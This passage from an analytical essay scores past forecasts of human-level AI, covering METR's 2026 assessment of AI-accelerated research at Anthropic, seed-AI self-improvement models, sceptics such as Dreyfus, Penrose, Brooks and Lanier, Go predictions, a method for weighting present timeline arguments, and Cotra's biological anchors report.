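If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Each extra experiment may also yield less, because researchers can test more ideas without having more good ones.

The most direct attempt to measure the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable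 ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI adds 72% of Anthropic's earlier pace, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace.

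Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the assessment appeared less than two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market launch, and that METR has close ties to the industry. The redactions seem a more serious weakness than the possible commercial motive, since METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and a finding of rapid self-improvement could alarm regulators as well as attract investors.

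Well-specified tasks may also be the wrong ones to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI should manage 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, with the length it managed in real work. The benchmark estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal research and 41 times too long for Google's. AI needs research skills to improve itself, so a rapid rise in benchmark scores may exaggerate self-improvement.

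### Google's two statements

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on the model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was automating some parts of the process. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

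Both statements can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, while the safety report was about the pace of the whole process. AI can do much of the work without raising the pace if the work is getting harder, just as chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain the pace of Moore's law. Progress would slow down without the AI, so it is a major cause of the gains even though the scores show no acceleration.

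Other explanations may contribute. The laboratory may have sped up in the weeks between the two statements. The interview was also about releasing models more often, which a company can do without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu was speaking generally in an interview, so the October finding deserves more weight.

The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real, since they may use AI differently, or it may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed.

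Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold Anthropic set itself for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI and not to more compute. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But we can't tell from a doubled pace whether an explosion has begun. A doubled pace fits the growth equation with r at 0.5 and steadily rising compute, in which case the pace will level off at about twice the old one. It also fits the early part of a curve with r above 1.

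Repeating METR's assessment on the next few generations of models would help distinguish these cases. If AI makes research twice as fast this year and four times as fast next year, while compute grows no faster than before, r is probably high. If the speed-up stays near twofold while the models keep improving, returns are diminishing. Forecasts that derive an early date from automated research depend on which case holds.

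An even better test would be an experiment in which a laboratory gives similar teams the same compute but different AI assistants, then compares how much each team improves a model. The laboratory would have to fix each team's resources, because a team that loses one tool will find another use for its computers. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August for security reasons, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. Removing AI and measuring the change in output could therefore give a misleading answer.

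### Reaching human level and going beyond it

| Step | Forecaster | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first machine requires a better understanding of the brain or thought | Good | Not yet testable | AI came close to human level without it, but no machine is ultraintelligent |
| An ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Good | Failed | None existed by 2000 |
| The software arrives after hardware has passed the brain | Vinge | Held, on Moravec's estimate | Leading models need clusters far faster than a brain |
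| A program reads and rewrites its own design | Yudkowsky | Reached by another route | Models help by writing code and running experiments for their successors |
| Self-improvement carries a program up to human level | Yudkowsky | Failed | People did most of the research that got AI close |
| AI speeds up AI research | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky | Held, at least at Anthropic | METR estimates roughly a doubling of pace, mostly due to AI |
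| Each gain makes the next easier | Yudkowsky | Not yet testable | A single rise in pace fits both rising and falling returns |
| Machines beyond human level improve themselves in an explosion | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky | Not yet testable | The condition has not come about |

Yudkowsky's target of 2010 depended on the step that failed, because he had no other way to get from a modest program to a human-level one. A program that is poor at programming can't do much to improve itself, so it starts with a very small A in the growth equation. People have to do the work until the program becomes useful, and they did so for decades. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, two months after the release of GPT-5, and thinks that causes other than AI played a large part at first.

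Current models also don't understand their own design in the way he had in mind. A model's abilities lie in billions of learned numbers, which neither its makers nor the model can read like a program. When an AI agent helps to build its successor, it writes training code, prepares data and watches the results, as a human researcher does. Salvaggio's question about what the "self" in self-improvement refers to is fair, since the agent usually leaves itself unchanged and works on a different model. This may not matter for an intelligence explosion, because each model can still make the next one better.

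Work in today's AI laboratories looks more like another of Vinge's routes, which he called intelligence amplification. He proposed teams in which people supply intuition and computers supply speed, and thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. A researcher directing several AI agents is such a team, though Vinge expected the human to remain the more capable partner for longer than now seems likely.

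A programmer who followed the seed AI model in 2005 would have looked for a small, elegant design that could understand itself, instead of the large networks that later worked. The model was much better as a guide to what to watch once AI could do research. Unlike most forecasts of the period, it gave people a reason to measure how much of a laboratory's work its own AI systems were doing.

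## Arguments that human-level AI was far off or impossible

Sceptics also had causal models, in which an obstacle such as the lack of a body or the poor quality of software would prevent human-level AI. These models deserve the same audit, but they are harder to score because few sceptics said how long their obstacle would last.

### What an impossibility claim rules out

An auditor should first establish which machines a claim covers. Sceptics often claimed that no computer could do a task, such as following ordinary speech, when their only support was that one method, such as hand-written rules, could not do it. The claim about all computers and the claim about one method therefore need separate scores.

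The auditor should then ask what the machine would be unable to do, since some arguments rule out less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still outperform people in every situation they will ever meet, so the proof does not rule out human-level AI.

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument rules out even less. Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word, and concluded that a program doing the same would not understand Chinese either. He accepted that a program might behave exactly like a person, so no program's behavior can refute him. Armstrong and colleagues still derive a prediction from his intuition. If only brain-like parts can understand, a team building AI from them should beat an equally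 good team using ordinary computers. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on ordinary digital chips, which counts against the prediction, though teams using brain-like hardware have had far less money.

The last thing to look for is a deadline, but many sceptics just said "never". Readers of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of part of the same analysis, argued about whether such a prediction can be tested. One said it can't, and another replied that a single counterexample refutes it, as aeroplanes refuted Lord Kelvin. The first reader conceded the point, but had usefully suggested splitting "never" into "not within ten years", "not within twenty" and so on, and comparing each with the simple guess that nothing will happen.

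We therefore count a claimed limit as wrong as soon as one machine does what the claim rules out, by any method. Until then, we count the claim as having held for each deadline that has passed, and as not yet testable for later dates.

### Dreyfus on rules and skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He expanded it into a book in 1972, which he updated in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

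Dreyfus's main argument was that experts act by recognising a situation as similar to earlier ones, drawing on a body and a lifetime of handling things. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at a speed given by a rule, while an experienced driver does it by feel and may not be able to state any rule. Dreyfus therefore thought that a program built from experts' rules would get only what beginners use. He also stressed that the meaning of a sentence depends on its context, and he described a cycle in AI research of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment.

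Dreyfus's 1965 report was an excellent diagnosis of the AI methods of the time, and expert systems and Cyc later ran into the problems he described. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but concluded after reading it that Dreyfus had been largely right for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly replied to Dreyfus and had often misrepresented him when they did.

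Dreyfus then extended this diagnosis to a claim about AI's limits, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought people would have to consider "non-digital automata" in the long run. Armstrong and colleagues fault him for this and disregard his later statement that he had never called AI impossible.

Muehlhauser is more lenient, because other passages in the report show that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. But this reading does not explain why Dreyfus looked to non-digital machines for a solution, and digital computers now handle ambiguity and context well. Dreyfus was right that human chess players do not examine enormous numbers of moves, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of them.

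Claude Shannon had made a similar diagnosis in 1961 without setting a limit. He said that computers were poor at recognising patterns, and that a better machine might spread each function over many components, so that no single component had an easily described job. He expected such a machine to be very hard to invent. The machine he described closely resembles a neural network, except that engineers now run neural networks on ordinary computers.

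By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that his objection to rule-based programs did not apply to neural networks. He still doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do without a humanlike body and human needs. Language models have no body, yet they generalise well enough to hold conversations and write programs, so his argument has failed for language. The best defence of it is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models were trained on the results of human experience. If so, they should stay weakest at tasks that people rarely describe in writing, such as folding laundry or calming a patient. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without practice in a robot body and comparing them on such tasks.

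### Penrose on computation and physics

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no program can reproduce human understanding. He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Simplified, the argument runs:

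1. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.
2. A human mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
3. The mathematician's understanding therefore goes beyond F, whichever system F is.
4. A formal system can describe whatever a program proves, so human understanding is not a program.
5. The brain obeys physics, so physics must include something that no computer can calculate.

Critics usually object to step 2. The mathematician knows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and a program can prove that conditional statement too. Nobody could check whether a system as complicated as a human mind is consistent, and people hold many inconsistent beliefs. Penrose answered this at length in 1994 but persuaded few logicians.

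Armstrong and colleagues find another gap in an older version of the argument, by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas treats a program as a perfect reasoner that instantly knows everything its axioms imply, but a real program may be as limited and fallible as a person. Armstrong and colleagues also extract a weaker prediction from his argument, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. There is little sign of that, and language models can explain Gödel's proof.

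For step 5, Penrose suggested that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, play a part in consciousness. His argument also required a new physical theory, because an ordinary computer can simulate known quantum mechanics, however slowly. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of Penrose's idea dispute Tegmark's assumptions.

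Penrose gave no date and no clear list of tasks that computers would fail. If he meant that they could not do original mathematics, he was wrong, since AI models have solved open problems. But a computer-checked proof follows from the usual axioms, and Gödel's theorem never prevented a program from finding such proofs. Penrose's defenders can still say that AI models prove theorems without understanding them. To make this testable, they would have to name something that only understanding makes possible, such as finding new axioms that mathematicians come to accept.

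### Brooks on a missing ingredient

In *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) asked why computer models of living things never worked as well as biology. He considered four explanations: a few wrong settings, too little complexity, too little computing power, or something fundamental that nobody had imagined.

He thought it unlikely that the settings were wrong. Neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three, for example, but he expected that someone would already have stumbled on such an improvement. Eleven years later, more layers turned out to matter a great deal. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "deep" learning in 2012 meant around 12 layers, when two or three had been typical until then. Researchers had tried deeper networks before, but few had enough data and computing power to train them well.

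Brooks was more open to the idea that AI lacked computing power. Deep Blue had no new way of planning, yet its extra speed made Kasparov feel that it played with a plan. Brooks wrote that if any of the first three explanations was right, AI would progress greatly once someone found what to fix, and the details would not be particularly surprising. This describes AI's progress after 2012 fairly well.

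The article gives most space to the possibility of an ingredient that nobody had yet imagined. Brooks compared biologists to scientists who find a working computer but have no concept of computation. Those scientists would need a new idea to understand it, but no new physics. He suggested that such an idea might let machines separate objects from their background, read facial expressions, tell living things from non-living ones and recognise objects in general. Neural networks now do all of these things using convolution and backpropagation, which both predate his article, so machine vision did not need an unknown principle.

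In *The Deep Question*, Brooks allowed that the idea might be wishful thinking and that his question "may not have an answer". His broader claim about living things could still be right. Nobody has a validated emulation of even the worm, although missing measurements may fully explain this. If researchers measured every synapse in a worm and how each one changes, and a detailed model still failed to behave like the animal, Brooks would have much better evidence for his claim.

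### Lanier on software, and the limits of chips

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that computers might keep getting faster for another twenty or thirty years but argued that software would not keep up. As an example, he wrote that his laptop ten years earlier had needed an hour to index its files, while his new, much faster one needed all night.

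One reason is that many programs take more than twice as long to handle twice as much data. If the time grows with the square of the amount of data, a computer that is ten times faster takes ten times as long to process ten times as many files. Lanier also blamed old code that nobody dares to replace, and "brittleness", the tendency of a program to fail completely because of a small error.

He concluded that computers would not become superintelligent engineers by about 2050 if the next half century of software resembled the last. He expected almost everyone to end up maintaining computers on a "planet of helpdesks" if chips kept improving for twenty or thirty years. The thirty years end four years from now, and there is no sign of most people becoming computer maintainers.

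Lanier was right about much ordinary software, but he assumed that AI would have the same faults. He complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Neural networks learn statistical patterns, and they usually still work if someone deletes a few of their connections. He considered whether a neural network might grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight, but rejected the idea because the parts of a system that change quickly never seemed to change very much. He mentioned in passing that speech recognition and translation had improved, and these exceptions were a better guide to AI than his laptop was. On most estimates, AI methods have since improved faster each year than the chips that run them.

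His strongest argument today is that even the best models are still less reliable than we expect ordinary employees to be. Brooks shares this worry. He once asked ChatGPT for help with Apple's new chips, and it gave him convincing names for functions that did not exist. He acknowledges that coding assistants have improved greatly since then. Companies can test reliability by counting how often people have to step in during long jobs and tracking whether that number falls.

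Lanier also warned that a machine might pass the Turing test because people had lowered their standards. Researchers can guard against this by using tasks with checkable results instead of a judge's impression.

Other forecasters predicted that chips would soon stop improving. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs found that the silicon dioxide insulation in a transistor stops working below about 0.7 nanometres, a thickness the industry planned to approach by 2012. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker. The physicist Laszlo Kish warned in 2002 that electrical noise and heat could break Moore's law within six to eight years. Clock speeds did stall, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000 and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years, though the H100 is nearly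 four times as large.

Muller and Kish each found a real obstacle to one way of improving chips. Using their work to dismiss Moravec's hardware forecast would have repeated Dreyfus's mistake of treating an obstacle to one approach as an obstacle to all of them.

### Predictions about Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, "maybe even longer". Hut was a Go fan and not an AI researcher, though people often cite his prediction as an expert's mistake.

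The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave good reasons for his view. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so four moves lead to 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Judging a position was an even bigger problem. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but in Go a single stone can turn a strong position into a lost one. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. He had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand, and it was still weak.

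Monte Carlo tree search provided a partial solution within ten years. A program using this method plays many partly random games from a position and evaluates the position by how often each side wins, so nobody has to write rules for evaluating it. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported about a decade after Deep Blue that a new algorithm could take on strong Go players. In 2009 a program called Fuego, which was given only the basic rules, beat a top professional on a small 9-by-9 board. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes Fuego as playing like a grandmaster.

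AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks trained first on millions of human moves and then on games it played against itself. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut's forecast. "I was way off, clearly," Hut said in a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, had come much closer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted a champion-level program within ten years, using brute force. He thought that clever ways of skipping bad moves could reduce the effective number of choices from 200 to about its fourth root. Looking twelve moves ahead would then take about

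200^(12/4) = 8 million positions,

though judging each one might mean examining up to a million more. He expected to make up the difference with hardware a million times as fast as Deep Blue. AlphaGo met his deadline but, according to its makers, examined thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Like Ana in the example of the two forecasters, Hsu had a good date and the wrong cause.

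Fotland was right about brute force, and the Go programmers who wanted patterns and intuition were right that a program needed them, but they did not foresee that a program could learn them itself. The New York Times had written that a win at Go would show AI becoming as good as real intelligence. That was wrong in the same way as the early belief about chess, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

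### How the claims scored

| Claim | Sceptic | Deadline | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules cannot capture skill and context | Dreyfus | None | Held | Expert systems and Cyc stayed brittle |
| Digital computers cannot handle ambiguity and context | Dreyfus | None | Failed | Neural networks on digital chips do |
| Humanlike use of language needs a human body | Dreyfus | None | Failed | Language models have none |
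| No program can have human understanding | Penrose | None | Not yet testable | He named no clear task that would settle it |
| Machine vision needs an unknown principle | Brooks | None | Failed | Older methods worked on a larger scale |
| Software does not improve as hardware does | Lanier | None | Failed for AI | Methods and hardware both improved quickly |
| Computers do not become superintelligent engineers | Lanier | About 2050 | Not yet testable | The date is still ahead |
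| Moore's law could break by 2010 | Kish | 2010 | Failed | Only clock speeds stalled |
| Brute force is useless for Go | Fotland | None | Held | AlphaGo relied on learned judgement |
| Computers may need a hundred years to win at Go | Hut | About 2097 | Failed | AlphaGo won in 2016 |

Someone who followed Dreyfus in 2005 would have rightly avoided hand-coded knowledge and might have worked on robots or neural networks. Penrose and Brooks suggested that new physics or new mathematics might be needed, but neither led to the methods that worked.

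### Sceptics who gave no date

A sceptic can be right for a long time without knowing much. One reader of *AI prediction case study 2* compared Dreyfus to a program that sorts items into two classes by always answering "A". Such a program is right 75% of the time if three-quarters of the items are A.

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each year. Someone who says "not this year" is right 97% of the time, but the chance that the event happens within twenty years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A long run of correct doubts is therefore weak evidence about whether the event will happen in the next twenty years. Dreyfus deserves more credit than a program that always gives the same answer, because he explained in advance why particular methods would fail.

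If a sceptic says only that AI is "far off", a reader cannot tell whether that means thirty years or three hundred. An auditor should not treat this as a forecast of timing and should score only the diagnosis. Crediting the sceptic for caution would reward them for omitting a date that could turn out to be wrong. The claim that nobody can know the date is different and calls for a wide spread of probabilities, as does McCarthy's range of five to 500 years.

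On 1 January 2018, Brooks made his scepticism easier to score by publishing a list of "no earlier than" dates, which he has reviewed every year since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he stands by his forecast that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, will not arrive before 2028. He also says he was too optimistic about how soon after that date they would arrive.

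A "no earlier than" date is a weak prediction because it counts as correct whether the event comes a year later or never. Brooks improved on this by also giving some events a latest date. He expected the "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, which is generous because they are deep neural networks.

He forecasts that the dexterity of robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This sets a clear, dated limit on the kind of skill that Dreyfus thought hardest for machines. To score the forecast fairly, someone should choose the measure now, such as the share of ordinary household objects that a robot can pick up and use as quickly as a person.

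## Using the audit to weight present timeline arguments

Most current arguments about when human-level AI will arrive resemble one of the old forecasts, so the audit can help readers decide how much weight to give each argument. The table below counts the scores that steps received for each kind of cause. Bostrom's 1998 paper has its own row because it combined two causes, and the work on learning from text is listed separately from hand-coded knowledge.

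| Kind of cause | Held | Another route | Failed | Not yet testable | Did it drive AI after 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer power | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes, with far more spending than expected |
| Computer power and neuroscience (Bostrom) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Computer power did, and new neuroscience mostly did not |
| Understanding or copying the brain | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Only through ideas from before 1990 |
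| Molecular nanotechnology | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Hand-coded knowledge and designed minds | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | No, though symbolic tools help |
| Learning from text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Self-improvement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Only since about 2025 |
| Obstacles named by sceptics | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | They blocked particular methods but not AI |

The counts are a poor guide by themselves. Four steps held in both the brain forecasts and the computer-power forecasts, but one of the brain steps was only that scanning would be expensive. The totals also depend on how the auditor splits the forecasts into steps. The last column is more useful because it concerns the cause itself.

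### Which models transferred

A causal model transfers when it remains accurate in conditions its author did not foresee. Few people before 2010 foresaw huge neural networks learning from text on the web, so the years from 2010 to 2025 are a fair test. Five of the twelve models in the audit, those of Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg, gave a central role to a factor that drove AI in that period. The other seven did not: those of Hawkins, Markram, Drexler, Lenat, Goertzel and Yudkowsky, and Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for brain emulation.

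Four features might explain the difference. The table shows how many models in each group had them.

| Feature | Of the five that transferred | Of the seven that did not | An exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input that people could measure | 5 | 3 | Lenat could count rules |
| More than one route to AI | 3 | 0 | Moravec's model transferred without it |
| No need for another unproven technology | 5 | 4 | Goertzel planned to combine known techniques |
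| Partial results along the way | 5 | 3 | Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s |

All four features were more common among the models that transferred. If we assigned the eight measurable inputs at random among the twelve models, all five successful models would get one only about 7% of the time. The corresponding figure for having more than one route is about 5%. But one or two results like these are not surprising when we test four explanations, and an auditor who knows what happened can easily see good features in the models that did well. All five successful models also treated faster computers as a main cause of AI, so the features may just describe forecasts about computers.

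The exceptions suggest a better version of the first explanation, in which a measurable input is useful mainly when someone has also measured its effect on ability. Lenat could count rules and Markram could count simulated neurons, but neither had measured how much more a system could do when the number doubled. Banko and Brill had such a measurement for text in 2001, and Kaplan's team had one for training compute in 2020. This explanation is still only a guess, because most forecasters of the 1990s had no such measurement.

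Twelve forecasters are a very small sample, and because they borrowed from each other, they may provide only as much evidence as two to four independent ones. They are also all judged against the same history. If Cyc had learned to read in 1995, the verdict on Lenat would improve, while those on Dreyfus, Banko and Brill, and several others would get worse. Much of the table thus depends on the fact that large neural networks worked when people trained them on a lot of data.

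### Turning verdicts into weights

One current argument about human-level AI extends trends in computing and test scores, and implies even odds of arrival by December 2030. A second is that AI will speed up AI research, which implies even odds by December 2028. A third is that missing abilities and other obstacles will cause delay, which implies even odds by December 2040. These dates are rounded versions of ones that people defend today.

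For simplicity, suppose that each argument implies the same chance of arrival in every year until AI arrives. If an argument gives even odds after m years, the chance that AI has still not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). Starting from December 2026, the combined date is the t that solves

w₁·2^(−t/4) + w₂·2^(−t/2) + w₃·2^(−t/14) = 0.5,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on trends, research and obstacles. With equal weights, t is 4.3 years, which means April 2031.

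We multiply each argument's weight by a likelihood ratio, which expresses how strongly the audited record favours that argument over the others, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Forecasts based on computer power did well, so the argument from trends gets a ratio of 2. Self-improvement has a mixed record and gets 1. The obstacles sceptics cited were mostly overcome, so their argument gets ½. These ratios are judgements that cannot be calculated from the table, and we deliberately kept them modest.

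Because the sample is small, each ratio could easily be half or twice its estimated value. The next table shows the earliest and latest dates within that range, and what happens if we reverse one verdict by swapping 2 for ½ or ½ for 2.

| Case | Trends | Research | Obstacles | Combined date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | April 2031 |
| Ratios of 2, 1 and ½ | 57% | 29% | 14% | August 2030 |
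| Earliest date with wider ratios | 31% | 62% | 8% | August 2029 |
| Latest date with wider ratios | 40% | 20% | 40% | March 2032 |
| Verdict on trends reversed | 25% | 50% | 25% | May 2030 |
| Verdict on obstacles reversed | 40% | 20% | 40% | March 2032 |

The audit moves the date eight months earlier, but the wider ratios allow dates on both sides of April 2031, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

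The verdict on trends has the best support, but reversing it moves the date by only three months, because the trend argument's date lies between the other two. Reversing the verdict on obstacles moves the date by nineteen months. An auditor should therefore spend the most effort on the arguments whose dates are furthest from the rest. But the sceptics seldom gave dates, so their forecasts offer the least evidence to check.

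The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the arguments is right. But AI could speed up research while a missing ability slowed it down, and no set of weights can represent that combination.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A later forecast can help check the explanations because it was not used to develop them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarised her report as giving a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

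Cotra used "anchors" from biology to estimate how much training compute such an AI would need. One started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Another counted the computation done by every animal brain during evolution, almost all of it in nematode worms. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them. She then projected spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone could afford to train the AI.

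The report has all four features in the table: it measured its main input, allowed for several possible requirements, needed no unproven technology, and implied that models would improve steadily. It also correctly predicted that ability would grow with effective compute. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that most of the report's assumptions had held up well but that its date no longer looked plausible.

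John Crox found the main reason in a 2025 review of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

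An error in a growth rate matters so much because it compounds. If effective compute has to rise by a factor of 10¹² and grows g-fold a year, the wait is

12 / log₁₀ g years.

This is 21.6 years for g = 3.6 and 11.7 years for g = 10.7, so starting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. A tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by only about one year at the fast rate and less than two years at the slow rate. Removing every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours or days hardly changes the report's result, though critics had focused much of their effort on the worms.

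Crox put the higher growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. But he also assumed that the models of 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research, and roughly half of the shift came from that assumption. The match with present expectations is therefore weaker evidence for the corrected model than it first appears.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute a network needed to match AlexNet at naming objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a machine that nobody has built. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster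 on a hard task than on an easy one.

Using the study's rate unchanged would not have fixed the forecast. Halving every 16 months is a gain of 68% a year. That would have raised total growth from 3.6-fold to about 4.7-fold and moved the date in the simple calculation from 2042 to 2038.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness early and warned that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for the rates at which computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. Using ranges instead would have produced a wider spread of dates, with a higher chance of an early one.

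Soon after its review, Astral Codex Ten added a further problem in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the machine learning methods of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. The estimate relied on comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, noted that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

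That can't be right if algorithms improve. Even at Cotra's 30% a year, twenty years of progress comes to 2.3 orders of magnitude, nearly the whole gap she estimated, and at 200% a year it comes to 9.5. The comparison therefore couldn't establish how far AI had got by 2020, and the forecast's starting point was a guess, as Moravec's had been.

Yudkowsky's objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was broader. Among other things, he expected that if current methods would need until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism addressed assumptions the report had explicitly not made about how people would develop such an AI. Both had a point. No replacement for large neural networks has appeared, although reasoning models did change how AI improves with computing.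 But Yudkowsky's argument required only that deep learning succeed quickly or that a new method appear, and deep learning did succeed quickly.

Cotra's median year is still ahead, so an auditor can't mark the date as failed. But the step about algorithms did fail, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her date to 2040. Her report shows that a model can have all four features, include the right cause and still be far off on timing. The features are therefore a much stronger reason to trust a model's account of what drives progress than to trust its date.

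### How recent forecasts have done

Recent experience is evidence against adding a few years to present forecasts, even though the old forecasts whose dates have passed were all too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

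| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
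| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came roughly 28 years before the median date they predicted. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

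He attributes his early errors partly to the change of pace in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He had also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

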